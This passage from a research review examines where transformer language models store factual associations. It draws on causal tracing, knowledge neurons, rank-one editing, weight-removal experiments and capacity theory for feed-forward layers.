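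The researchers then searched for a minimal path, a set of blocks that are all necessary. They passed the name's vectors only through the chosen blocks. At the blocks in between, they substituted vectors from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They allowed a skip only if the model still answered "German".

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
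| Average path length, counting the embedding table | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one block | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

A name therefore usually has to pass through several blocks, and no single block retrieves the fact. Skipping blocks is much less common in Llama, where two thirds of paths skip none. The alternative paths are longer, end deeper in the network and make large jumps. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also build a working path by joining the start of one path to the end of the other.

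The finished vector is necessary for recall but often not enough. When the researchers replaced it and everything above it with vectors for the other person, the model lost the correct answer in more than 99% of cases. But when they kept the finished vector for the higher layers and replaced the name's vectors in all earlier layers, Llama still gave the correct answer in only 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44.0%. For many facts, later positions must therefore also read the name's vectors from earlier layers.

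Hochman and colleagues also tried to get the models to write out the whole name from the vectors along each path. They succeeded with at least one vector for only 12.9% of names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Either a model can retrieve a fact without first forming a vector that encodes the whole name, or this test misses many such vectors.

They call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". Their results are strong evidence against a single store for each fact, but are consistent with the version of the standard account in which many feed-forward layers add attributes. Their "layers" are whole blocks, each containing both attention and a feed-forward layer, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Some of the necessary blocks may also only assemble the name or put the fact into a usable form.

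The early end of the main path does not show where all the knowledge is stored either. A name's vector can be ready for later attention heads to read even if those heads' weights supply part of the association. Most of the prompts also put the request before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The blocks at "Merkel" can then retrieve the requested attribute directly, which they can't do when the name comes first. The researchers found no consistent effect of word order, but they tested few prompts that put the name first.

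It is also unclear whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation. The researchers found these paths by intervening, and acknowledge that the paths could be remnants of training. When the researchers changed what the skipped blocks received, the alternative paths ended even deeper, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama. The lengths of the main paths barely changed, so the finding that recall takes several steps is more certain than exactly where the alternative paths are.

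### One name with different answers

Even a complete name may not determine a fact. "The National Archives" can refer to an institution in Washington or one in Kew, so an earlier mention of Britain should change the answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines a similar case, in which the year changes the answer. The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus".

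They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that each model answered correctly for at least two different years. Blocking attention from the name to the year in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the year in the middle and later layers also lowered it. The year thus affects the answer both through the name and by a route that bypasses it.

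To see what changes at the name, the researchers copied the vector at its last token from the run for one year into the run for another. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the score of the second's, but hardly changed the scores of answers for other years. A general "year" direction, estimated from other names, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change is specific to the named thing. In the direct route, upper feed-forward layers help turn the information about the year into a preference for the right answer.

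Niwa and colleagues show that the set of attributes held in the vector at a whole name, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo", changes if the relevant context comes before the name. In the standard account, that vector might hold a fixed set of attributes from which later attention selects.

### How far the account holds across models

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists two main hypotheses, that feed-forward layers hold the knowledge and that attention matters more. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) suggested the answer depends on the model. The researchers compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models completed correctly.

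In most GPT and Llama models, causal tracing again showed large effects from early feed-forward layers at the end of the name. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, in some models larger than that of restoring feed-forward outputs. But the result was quite different when Choe and colleagues restored the name's vector and kept either the attention or the feed-forward layers at their noisy values, as Meng and colleagues had done. The table shows how much the restoration effect fell when they did this in the layers where each kind's effects were most concentrated.

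| Model | Attention held at noisy values | Feed-forward held at noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues argue that this test underestimates attention's role, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They put more trust in a third test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the name's last token and counted the plausible attributes among the model's top 50 output tokens. Zeroing early attention layers lowered this count substantially in most Qwen models, so Choe and colleagues concluded that these models store many facts in early attention.

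The standard account could also explain these results. If early attention in Qwen recognises the name and feed-forward layers then supply the facts, restoring attention should help a great deal and removing it should do harm. Once the researchers restore a vector that already identifies the named thing, holding attention at its noisy values should have little effect, while doing the same to feed-forward layers should have a large one. The table shows this pattern. Meng and colleagues also saw a stronger effect of early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather the name in only one or two layers.

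The Qwen pattern persisted in a control with single-token names, which complicates this explanation because such names have no pieces to gather. But noise affects only the name, so what attention restores at that position must still come from the name's own token. It could be a stored fact or just a clean copy of the token's identity, and causal tracing cannot distinguish the two. A better test would transfer the attention output from one name to another while keeping the feed-forward outputs fixed, then check whether the model assigns the first name's attributes to the second.

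The results also varied within model families. Early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large during causal tracing, and Llama 3.2 3B depended on it in the third test. Choe and colleagues compared the models' feed-forward width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

Park and Jo's results in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) support a smaller difference between model families. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the main early effect was in feed-forward layers at the name's last token. Of these two, only Qwen also showed a secondary effect from early attention. The main site was the same in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and can attend in both directions, but the effects were weaker and more spread out. Dream also showed an attention effect similar to Qwen's, which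 it may have inherited because it started from Qwen's weights.

Other studies extend this account, with some variation. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced causal tracing on Gemma 2 2B and found that feed-forward layers mattered most relative to attention in layers 3 to 10. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found early effects at the name and later ones at the end of the prompt in every language model it tested, but these effects appeared in both attention and feed-forward layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that attention's effect at the name spiked in the first layer of one diffusion model. Information about the fact stayed at the name until about layer 25, then moved to the masked position.

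Two mixture-of-experts models differed in how much a single expert contributed to recall at the final position of the prompt. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to names and restored expert outputs at that position. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of 128 experts accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. In Mixtral, the most promising single expert did worse than the other active one, and only the pair chosen by the router had a specific effect. Because they intervened only at the final position, their results don't show which experts add facts at the name.

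Recall therefore follows the same general route across many model designs. The model processes the name early, at or near its last token, and uses the result later at the position of the answer. How attention and feed-forward layers divide this work is less certain. The findings on the route are also not fully independent, because Meng, Geva, Hochman, Choe, Park and Lu all drew their prompts from CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues built. Its prompts are short statements with a name, a relation and usually a one-token answer, and most of these studies kept only facts that the model already completed correctly. A fact that takes a paragraph to explain, such as how the Internet Archive decides what to preserve, may not follow the same route.

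## What editing and removing weights shows

If a model stores a fact in certain weights, changing those weights should change its answers about that fact and little else. Since 2021, researchers have tested this by silencing neurons, writing new facts into feed-forward layers and deleting parts of weight matrices. These interventions often change the model's answers, but using them to work out where the model stored the original fact is harder than it first seemed.

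### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT-base, which has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its 12 layers. They used prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron at the position of the blank. If $\bar a$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(a)$ the probability of the right answer when the activation is $a$, the score is

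$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a)\,d\alpha = P(\bar a) - P(0).$$

The second equality follows from basic calculus. The score is how much the model's probability for the correct answer would fall if this neuron alone were turned off. Dai and colleagues kept neurons that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for a fact, and adjusted the threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The resulting average of 4.13 therefore reflects their choice of threshold and is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

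Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Switching off neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. These results confirm that the selected neurons matter, but the score used to select them already measured much the same effect. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while pairs with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons found for the capital of Ireland may therefore represent the relation "capital of" more than Ireland.

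To rewrite a fact, the researchers subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. However, because this edit writes the new answer directly into the value vectors, it could work with any neuron that is active enough at the blank, whatever its value vector held before.

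### Rank-one editing

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in 2022 to test their account of factual recall. It changes one fact by altering the second matrix, $W_2$, of a single feed-forward layer. In ROME, the key is the whole pattern of coefficients across the layer's neurons instead of the input vector of one cell, and the value is the layer's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method has three steps:

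1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and average the neurons' coefficients at the name's last token. This average is the key, $c_*$.
2. Search by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ at that position that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key $c_*$ retrieves the value $v_*$.

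With keys and values as row vectors, the new matrix is

$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{\Sigma^{-1}c_*^{\top}\,(v_* - c_*W_2)}{c_*\,\Sigma^{-1}c_*^{\top}} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ records how strongly the neurons fire, separately and together, in Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $c_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other pattern $c$, the output shifts by a fraction of the same correction:

$$s(c) = \frac{c\,\Sigma^{-1}c_*^{\top}}{c_*\,\Sigma^{-1}c_*^{\top}} .$$

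Suppose one neuron fires at every "archive" and a second fires only at "Internet Archive". The key for the Internet Archive is then (1, 1), and the pattern for a city archive is (1, 0). If $\Sigma$ were the identity matrix, an edit about the Internet Archive would also affect the city archive at half strength. If $\Sigma$ instead had the entries 4 and 1 on its diagonal, because the first neuron is more active in ordinary text, the edit would affect the city archive at only one-fifth strength. Using $\Sigma$ thus makes the edit depend more on the neurons that are specific to a name.

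Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | New answer more probable than old | The same, with a rephrased prompt | Similar subjects keep their right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

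After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, so the edit did more than make it repeat one sentence. The model still gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field. But the new answer's average lead over the old one fell from 98 percentage points on the original prompt to 63 on rephrased ones.

MEMIT, the team's later method, spreads an update over several layers and can insert many facts at once. ROME's equation works for any weight matrix, as does the description of neurons as memory cells. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the equation to a model that isn't a transformer. Evidence about storage therefore has to come from how an edit generalises and where it works.

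### Removing the weights behind memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed weights based on curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to some directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat along them. It stays curved along directions that many texts share.

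For each matrix $W$, they estimated the covariance of the vectors that enter it and of the gradients at its output. If these have eigenvectors $v_j$ and $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, the matrix is a sum of components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^{\top}Wv_j)\,u_iv_j^{\top},$$

and $\lambda_i\mu_j$ approximates the curvature of each component. Merullo and colleagues kept the most curved components until they had 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They did this to the two input matrices of the gated feed-forward layers 23 to 25 in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. In terms of memory cells, they changed the keys and left the values alone.

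| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recalling facts thus depends more on these narrowly used weights than reading a supplied text does. Accuracy seems to fall most on rarer facts. It barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. The frequency ranking is approximate because the researchers took it from a related model and a proxy measure.

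Removing the weights harmed arithmetic even more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The experiment can't distinguish whether the removed weights hold memorised sums or take part in precise calculation. It removed no comparable weights from attention layers, so it doesn't show that feed-forward layers hold more of the facts than attention layers do. Overall perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the damage was not confined to memorised text.

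Merullo and colleagues got nearly the same result when they instead removed the weakest directions of the matrices in layer 21, measured without regard to curvature. Verbatim recitation of training passages fell to 3.0%, compared with 3.4% for the curvature method, and recitation of historical quotations fell to 17.5%, compared with 16.1%. Interventions outside layers 23 to 25 can therefore also interrupt recitation.

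### From an effect to a place of storage

An edit to a model can succeed at any necessary step between the name and the answer, so its success doesn't by itself show that the fact is stored where the edit was made. Similarly, a reader at a record office who receives the wrong letter can't tell from that alone whether someone replaced the letter in its box, changed the catalogue entry or swapped a shelf label.

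In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They used ROME to edit 652 facts that GPT-J knew, applying it at nine layers. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their changes. On average, ROME still achieved 99% of the maximum possible rise in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

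At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Success rates were so close to 100% that there was little variation for tracing to explain, but the result also held for other measures of success, another dataset and other editing methods. When Hase and colleagues changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noisy name as in causal tracing, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

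They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, so many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This weakens ROME's success as evidence of where a fact is stored, but it doesn't refute causal tracing, which tests where the model carries the information in a normal run. The two methods also agree on token position, since ROME works best at the last token of the name, where tracing finds the largest early effects.

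*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of localization. Earlier researchers had selected 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because a probe could read truthfulness from them, and had made the model more truthful by shifting those heads' outputs. The same shift did much less at random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads did as well as the selected ones. They also tried editing single heads chosen at random, and for five of the 24 they tried, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning across all the attention layers.

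This result is about truthfulness, a broad tendency, and attention heads, so it doesn't apply directly to facts in feed-forward layers. The concern about method still applies, because ROME also uses optimisation to find its value $v_*$. A powerful enough search may find a vector that produces "Paris" at many places in the model that never stored "Seattle".

The kinds of intervention therefore support different conclusions:

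| Result | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off neurons removes an answer | The model needs them for that answer on these prompts | Whether they hold the fact, help to recognise the name or pass the answer on |
| Switching off neurons has no effect | The model can manage without them | Whether they hold a spare copy |
| A new association changes the answer | The layer can carry the new answer in a form that later layers use | Where the old answer came from |
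| Removing weights harms one ability more than another | The first ability depends more on those weights | Whether they held the content or the means of reaching it |

The second row matters because Hochman and colleagues found more than one working route for most facts. The last row applies to Merullo and colleagues, who altered only keys. Jia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which editing keys generally worked better than editing values, so the part where edits work best may not be the part that holds the answer.

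Removing weights would be stronger evidence of storage if the model lost one fact, however the prompt was worded, but still recognised the name and kept its other facts. Even then, the weights might only extract that fact from content stored elsewhere. Researchers would also have to show that inserting the intact layer's output into the damaged model restores the fact, and that the layer's input did not already contain it.

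### Facts or associations between words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for singular "this" and "that" and another for plural "these" and "those". The search identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Turning this neuron off also made "both", "several" and "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" often precedes plural nouns but can also precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The researchers concluded that the neuron reflects word co-occurrence more than a grammatical rule.

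Turning off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.7% to 47.9% for knowledge-neuron edits to facts, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

ROME edits were much more reliable but narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 96–100% on the edited statements and much lower on reversed ones. Another edit made the model write "the authors near the taxi drivers is" without affecting sentences about pilots.

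Some of these findings are weaker objections than they appear. A layer can store both grammatical patterns and facts, so finding grammar there doesn't rule out facts. ROME is meant to leave other subjects alone, so an edit keyed to "the authors" shouldn't affect sentences about the pilots. Meng and colleagues had already reported that their edits work in only one direction. The reversal curse also affects facts learned in ordinary training, so the edits may reproduce how models store facts. Whether one-way associations count as knowledge depends partly on what "knowledge" means.

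*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) provides a broader test. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 4,000 edits and their consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, that sibling's profession becomes the profession of one of Prince's siblings, while his mother stays the same. The study counted only edits that had worked and related facts that the model had known beforehand. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the average scores were:

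| Test | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Other facts that follow logically | 26.5% |
| Questions that combine the edit with a fact about the new answer | 37.9% |
| Questions that reach the edited subject through another one | 37.7% |
| Unrelated facts about the same subject stay the same | 37.6% |

Weak reasoning explains only part of the low scores. When the researchers left the weights alone and stated the new fact in the prompt, the average score was more than 10 points higher than with ROME for GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher for LLaMA. The models could therefore draw many of the inferences when the fact was in the prompt, but not when it had been edited into the weights.

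This counts against the idea that a model retrieves a fact only from the edited layer. But the model may have learned the fact's consequences separately, from different texts. Editing the original fact would then leave those consequences unchanged, even if the edit changed exactly the right weights.

Newer models have similar problems. Park and Jo ran 100 RippleEdits cases on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and scores for keeping unrelated facts about the subject were only 41–65%, though for varying subsets of the edits. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives examples of Llama 3.1 getting single details wrong after researchers edited whole passages into it. In one passage, a politician was first elected to a local council at 25, but the edited model answered 35. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

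### The word form or the thing it names

When a name comes before the question, ROME's key can't depend on the question. Every mention of "Space Needle" therefore retrieves much the same altered value, whether the question is about its city or its architect. The search for $v_*$ has to find a value that changes one attribute and preserves the others, and the poor retention of unrelated facts suggests that it often fails.

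The same equation explains why several edits to one subject can interfere with each other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) warns that editing methods tend to overlook this case. If two edits use the same key in the same layer, the second sets the output for that key to its own $v_*$, which undoes the first edit unless $v_*$ also preserves it.

Tests with aliases show whether edits reach beyond the exact wording of a name. CounterFact's rephrased prompts can't show this because they keep the subject's name unchanged, as Hase and colleagues point out. RippleEdits includes aliases, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, and edits carried over to them in at least 86.8% of tests for every model and method. This is the best evidence that an edit can attach to something more general than a word form. Two names for one person may already produce similar patterns of neuron activity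 by the layer that ROME edits.

The score probably overstates how general the edits are, because the benchmark kept only aliases for which the model already knew the relevant facts, and some aliases contain the original name. In an example from Niu and colleagues with no such filter, GPT-2 XL was edited to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a "toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Their larger synonym test doesn't settle whether edits carry over to aliases, because it changed the wording of the answer (from "linguistics" to "linguist") and not the name in the prompt.

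Whether an unedited model recalls a fact also depends partly on the name used in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for the same facts under different names. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changing a name's spelling or punctuation mattered less than using an alias or abbreviation. Accuracy was higher for names that appeared more frequently in the training text, and often also for people or things that appeared more frequently under any name. The models therefore seem to share some knowledge between names, but not in a form they can retrieve from every name.

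Aliases test whether two names retrieve the same thing. Edits appear to be largely untested on names shared by different things, and Nishida and colleagues deliberately excluded such names. Researchers could test this with "The National Archives", which names both an American and a British institution. They could edit a model to place the American one in another city, using texts that make the country clear, and then ask the model about the British one.

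Standard ROME would probably change both, because it averages the key over random texts, which loses the context that distinguishes them. A fairer test would take the key only from American contexts. If the British institution then stayed in Kew, the edit would depend on more than the words of the name. The same procedure could test whether editing "archive" in the sense of a compressed file leaves the record-office sense unchanged.

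## Why training puts associations in feed-forward layers, and how many fit

ROME treats a feed-forward matrix as a memory for pairs of whole vectors, and each edit adds one more pair. If we treat everything in the matrix as such pairs, we can estimate how many associations it can hold. This view also helps explain why training tends to put common associations in feed-forward layers.

### Many pairs in one matrix

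Suppose a matrix has to turn each of $N$ key vectors $k_i$ into its own value vector $v_i$. The simplest solution is a sum over all pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i^{\top} v_i .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is entry $a$ of the key times entry $b$ of the value. Every pair therefore affects every entry of $W$. Multiplying one of the keys by $W$ gives

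$$k_j W = (k_j\cdot k_j)\,v_j + \sum_{i\neq j} (k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

If the keys have length one, the first term is exactly the right value. The sum after it is cross-talk, which contains every other value, weighted by how similar its key is to $k_j$. Keys at right angles to each other would produce no cross-talk, but only $d$ of them fit in $d$ dimensions. As with superposition, many more pairs fit if the keys are only almost at right angles, but this produces some cross-talk.

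Each value vector's score is its dot product with the output, and the answer is the value with the highest score, much as a model's final step scores the vocabulary. In an invented example, all keys and values are random unit vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. Each unrelated key-value pair adds the product of two such dot products to a score, typically about 0.001 in size. Over $N$ pairs, these contributions give the score a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}/1000$.

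| Stored pairs | Score of the right answer | Spread of the wrong scores | Largest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1 | about 0.1 | about 0.4 |
| 100,000 | about 1 | about 0.32 | about 1.4 |

With 10,000 pairs, recall succeeds. The right answers' scores also vary, but the lowest of the 10,000 is about 0.6. With 100,000 pairs, recall fails for about nine keys in ten because at least one wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

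One matrix can thus hold ten times as many pairs as it has dimensions. The pairs are stored in superposition, so no entry is reserved for any one of them. Setting a random tenth of the matrix's million entries to zero would lower the correct values' scores to about 0.9 and hardly change the spread, so the matrix would still recall all 10,000 pairs. An ablation study would not locate any single pair, even though each key retrieves its own value.

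The keys in a language model aren't random. For example, the vector at "archive" in a text about libraries is similar to the one in a text about software. If their dot product were 0.8, the library key would give its own value a score of about 1 and the software value a score of about 0.8. With 10,000 stored pairs, cross-talk from the other pairs would make the software value score higher about 8% of the time. A matrix can distinguish the senses of a word more reliably if earlier layers have already made their vectors less similar.

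### What theory says about capacity

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a $d \times d$ matrix of this kind can store about $d^2$ key-value pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result assumes random vectors and a different value for every key. If many keys share a value, the capacity may fall to about $d$ pairs. This matters for storing facts because different subjects can share a value, as when many institutions are in Washington.

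A feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden neurons can store about $md$ pairs. In the proof, the nonlinear step in effect raises the dot product of two keys to a power. Squaring, for example, leaves a perfect match at 1 but shrinks a chance match of 0.03 to 0.0009, which reduces cross-talk. Nichani and colleagues also trained small memories of both types, and the number of pairs they could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew as predicted. No design can do much better, because if each of $N$ keys has a random answer out of $M$, the weights must contain at least $N\log_2 M$ bits to get them all right.

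Nichani and colleagues then asked where a small transformer could store facts. Each input contained a subject token, a relation token and irrelevant tokens, and the answer depended on the subject and the relation together. They proved that one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer can answer every question if *either* layer has enough parameters, roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The two layers would store the facts differently:

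- Attention can map the subject to the sum of all its answers, and the relation to the sum of all answers of that type. Only the right answer is in both sums, so it scores highest.
- Alternatively, attention adds the subject and relation vectors together, and the feed-forward layer maps the result to the answer.

The attention solution looks up each token separately and adds the results, much as Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. Its storage is token-keyed, even though the answer depends on both. The feed-forward solution is context-keyed, because it can retrieve the answer only from the two tokens together.

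Nichani and colleagues could also exchange feed-forward parameters for attention parameters in small trained models. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, accuracy stayed close to 100% as long as attention was large enough to find the two relevant tokens. They left open whether large language models store facts in similar ways.

### How many bits a trained model holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. The biographies gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in varying sentences. Because the attributes were random, Allen-Zhu and Li could use a model's errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

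After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The facts about each person, excluding the name, amount to 47.6 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could store facts about nearly four million people. After further training, the models could also use these facts to answer questions, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies.

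*How much do language models memorize?* (2025), by John Morris and colleagues, reports a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

These densities are much higher than the invented matrix's. Choosing one of 10,000 values takes about 13.3 bits, so the matrix's 10,000 pairs, spread over a million parameters, come to only 0.13 bits per parameter. Training evidently produces a more efficient arrangement than a plain sum of outer products.

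At 2 bits per parameter, the 57 million feed-forward parameters of GPT-2 small could hold about 113 million bits, or about 2,250 for each token in its vocabulary. Specifying one token takes 15.6 bits, so the layers would have room for about 140 associations per token. For "archive", these might include "file", "documents" and "library".

GPT-2 small probably stores less than this about its tokens, because the same space also has to hold names, phrases and grammar, and ordinary training text is less dense with facts than the biographies. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless for the task, Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

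### Building a layer that stores facts

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) describes the most literal way to write down feed-forward weights that store associations by token, which is to give each vocabulary item its own cell. The cell's key is the token's embedding, and its value holds the logarithm of the probability of each possible next token. The cell for "archive" would therefore store which words usually follow it. GPT-2 small would need 50,257 cells in one layer to do this, but each of its layers has only 3,072.

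More efficient designs let associations share cells. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into two steps. An encoder maps each key to a compressed version of its value, and a linear decoder expands it. This design needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' construction. It also works for almost any set of keys and values for which a solution exists, though Dugan and colleagues proved that it reaches the theoretical limit only for some of them. How easily a decoder can tell the values apart closely predicted the required size in both constructed and conventionally trained layers ($R^2$ above 0.97).

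Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a simpler gated layer with random input weights. They measure how far the right answer's score exceeds that of its closest competitor. For $F$ facts, this margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk, as in the matrix example. The margin stays positive if the number of parameters grows in proportion to $F\log F$, which matches the theoretical limit.

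A positive margin is enough if the layer receives the exact key. But in a transformer, the key comes from attention, which also brings in some information from irrelevant tokens. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use a layer reliably only when the margin was well above zero. This fits an earlier finding by Dugan and colleagues that packing more facts into a layer makes it harder for the transformer to use.

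The result for transformers assumes that this noise stays below a limit and that the keys and values point evenly in all directions. Real embeddings tend to cluster, and Garcia and colleagues show that clustering raises the number of parameters needed. They tested the layers only in single-block transformers. To store the same facts, their best construction needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent, so it doesn't fully explain how trained layers store facts.

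They also proved that, under a mild condition, any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a memory of its own inputs and outputs. Like the key-value reading, this holds whatever the weights contain, so it is not evidence of storage.

Both teams used their layers to replace facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-block transformer around a frozen layer that stored who wrote which books, then swapped in a layer with 10% of the facts changed. The model gave the new answers and kept the others almost perfectly, scoring 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. Feed-forward layers can therefore serve as replaceable stores of facts if the rest of the model learns to use them that way. In an ordinary language model, all the layers are trained together, and training doesn't require stored facts to be kept separate from the rest of the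 model.

### Why training favours feed-forward layers

Training pushes weights towards sums of outer products. If a matrix receives $x$ and the gradient of the loss at its output is $g$, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\,x^{\top}g$. Each example therefore adds an outer product of the input and an output correction. This is true of both attention's value matrices and feed-forward layers, so the difference between them has to come from the vectors they receive.

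In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied this difference in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 256 characters. One character served as a trigger. Half the time, the next character was a generic one, the same in every sequence. Otherwise it was a target that differed between sequences, so the model had to find it after an earlier trigger in the same sequence. Similarly, in ordinary language, "the" is nearly always plausible after "in", whereas a particular place name depends on what came before.

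The trained model correctly gave the generic character a probability of about 0.5. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The generic association was therefore in that layer, while attention had learned to focus on targets and ignore generic characters. The model learned the generic association within a few steps and the targets later.

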